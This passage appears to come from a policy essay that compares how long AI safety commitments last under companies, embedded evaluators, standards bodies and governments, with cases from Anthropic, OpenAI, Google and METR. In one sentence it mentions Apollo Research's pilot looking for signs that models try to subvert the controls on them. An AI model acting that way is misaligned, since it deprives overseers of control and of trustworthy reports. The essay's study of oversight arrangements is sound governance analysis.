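Companies have also kept burdensome promises. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards its policy required, including software that blocks help with chemical and biological weapons, though it wasn't certain that its models had crossed the threshold for them. In the same month, it narrowed the matching security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders.

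In the same week that it gave up the pause, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic thus kept one promise under heavy pressure from a customer but gave up another under pressure from competitors. Losing a customer has a known cost, whereas falling behind competitors threatens the company's whole strategy.

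Some policies have become stronger. On the day Google dropped its weapons pledge, it published a tougher version of its framework for dangerous capabilities. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

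Even so, the policies change quickly. By July 2026 Anthropic's policy was less than three years old and already in its ninth version, and five of the nine versions dated from that year. Most of the revisions were small, and several were improvements, but a regulator or customer who relied on a particular sentence would have had to check each new version for it.

### What unsettles private promises, and what steadies them

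A change of leadership can end a company's commitment as easily as an election can end a government's. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control superhuman AI. Ten months later the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. In between, OpenAI's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. They had the legal power to overrule management but couldn't use it against the people who supplied the company's money and labor.

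Several developers have tried to protect their aims through their legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and under Delaware law its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a member of the public harmed by a careless release has no claim under it. The shareholders who sue must also normally own at least 2% of the shares between them. A company can also give up its public benefit status, as xAI did in 2024 without announcing it.

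OpenAI's version is harder to drop than an ordinary company policy because the attorneys general of Delaware and California can hold the company to it. They agreed not to object to its restructuring in October 2025 after it accepted several conditions. Under those conditions, its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and on safety questions the directors must consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' returns.

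Contracts and liability work in a similar way. A developer can't rewrite a contract without the other party's agreement, though the other party may itself want the safeguard removed, as the Pentagon did. A developer also remains liable for damage even if it deletes every promise from its website. In each case the promise becomes steadier because a court or a public official can enforce it, so these private arrangements still depend on the state.

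### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, comparing them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasizes that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. The company can, however, require some redactions.

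Those redactions soon left readers to take much of a METR estimate on trust. The estimate, published on November 5, was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews with staff, and used internal data on computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers.

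METR could at least disclose that the redactions had happened and whether they affected its conclusions. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the text. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The US institute, which the White House told in June to stop publishing, had no comparable freedom.

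OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Altman pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer. About nine weeks later, on November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge but welcomes it as a step OpenAI took voluntarily.

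Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December with a few models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI. They also get the models' unedited reasoning and selected safety tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, so the public will learn least about systems that OpenAI has not yet released. The safety committee of OpenAI's parent foundation will receive the unredacted findings.

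Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

No law requires either company to continue. OpenAI can end its pilots by not renewing them, and the terms of Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, aren't final. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and has social ties to AI companies that would disqualify a financial auditor. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's later criticism suggests it is more independent than Gyges expected. But METR has not yet had to publish a finding that would delay a profitable release. A developer that dismissed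 its evaluators over an unwelcome report would risk only its reputation, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

There is also no settled way to fund independent evaluation, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges. It announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in reassuring them.

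### Standards bodies and nonprofits

Standards bodies are the steadiest private stewards. The International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies, reviews each of its standards at least every five years, and no company or government can rewrite one alone. That pace is slow for frontier AI, and following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

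Nonprofits can stick to one mission for decades, but they need funders and, if they test models, the cooperation of developers. The FTX Future Fund, a large donor to AI safety work, collapsed along with its parent cryptocurrency exchange in November 2022. Its staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says several developers have given it access to theirs. If one withdrew access, METR could study only what that developer had released.

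### Comparing the stewards

| Steward | How long commitments last | Notice of a change | Who can object | If the steward breaks the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, by executive order | Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months | None required | Courts, if the president exceeds his powers | Outsiders can seldom enforce an order |
| Legislature, by statute | Usually many years | Public debate, often for months | Legislators, and voters at the next election | Courts can sometimes compel the government to act |
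| Developer, by its own policy | From 16 to 80 months in the three cases above | None required | Directors, and informally staff and customers | Usually nothing, unless a law or contract covers the promise |
| Embedded evaluator | Six weeks to four months in OpenAI's known pilots | Depends on the agreement | Both parties | Depends on the agreement |
| Standards body | Years | Drafts and votes among members | Members | Little beyond lost credibility |

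Developers' promises have lasted somewhat longer than the most fragile government policies, but three cases are too few for a reliable comparison. All three also come from developers that made notable promises. A statute is harder to change than any company policy. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's rules after consulting the trust, so the board is the only veto player in Tsebelis's terms.

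Private promises also tend to weaken at the same time as public ones. Google dropped its weapons pledge two weeks after Trump returned to office, and Anthropic cited the political climate when it gave up the pause. Fear of losing a race affects both ministers and chief executives. A company's promise is therefore a weaker backup for a government's than it seems, just as several states facing the same lobbying offer less protection than their number suggests.

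The companies' biggest disadvantage is that outsiders have little say in their decisions. Voters can punish a government that drops a safeguard, and opposition politicians can force a debate. Nobody outside Anthropic could vote on removing the pause, although that might affect people everywhere. California's frontier law helps a little by penalizing developers that break their published frameworks. But developers have up to 30 days after a significant change to publish the new text and their reasons. Anthropic also keeps its compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it can drop a promise from the policy without changing the document the law covers.

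Legislators could fix part of this problem without deciding how safe a model must be. They could require a developer to announce any weakening of its safety policy 90 days before it takes effect, and to let its outside evaluators comment publicly in the meantime. The developer could still go ahead, but customers, staff and legislators would have time to respond.
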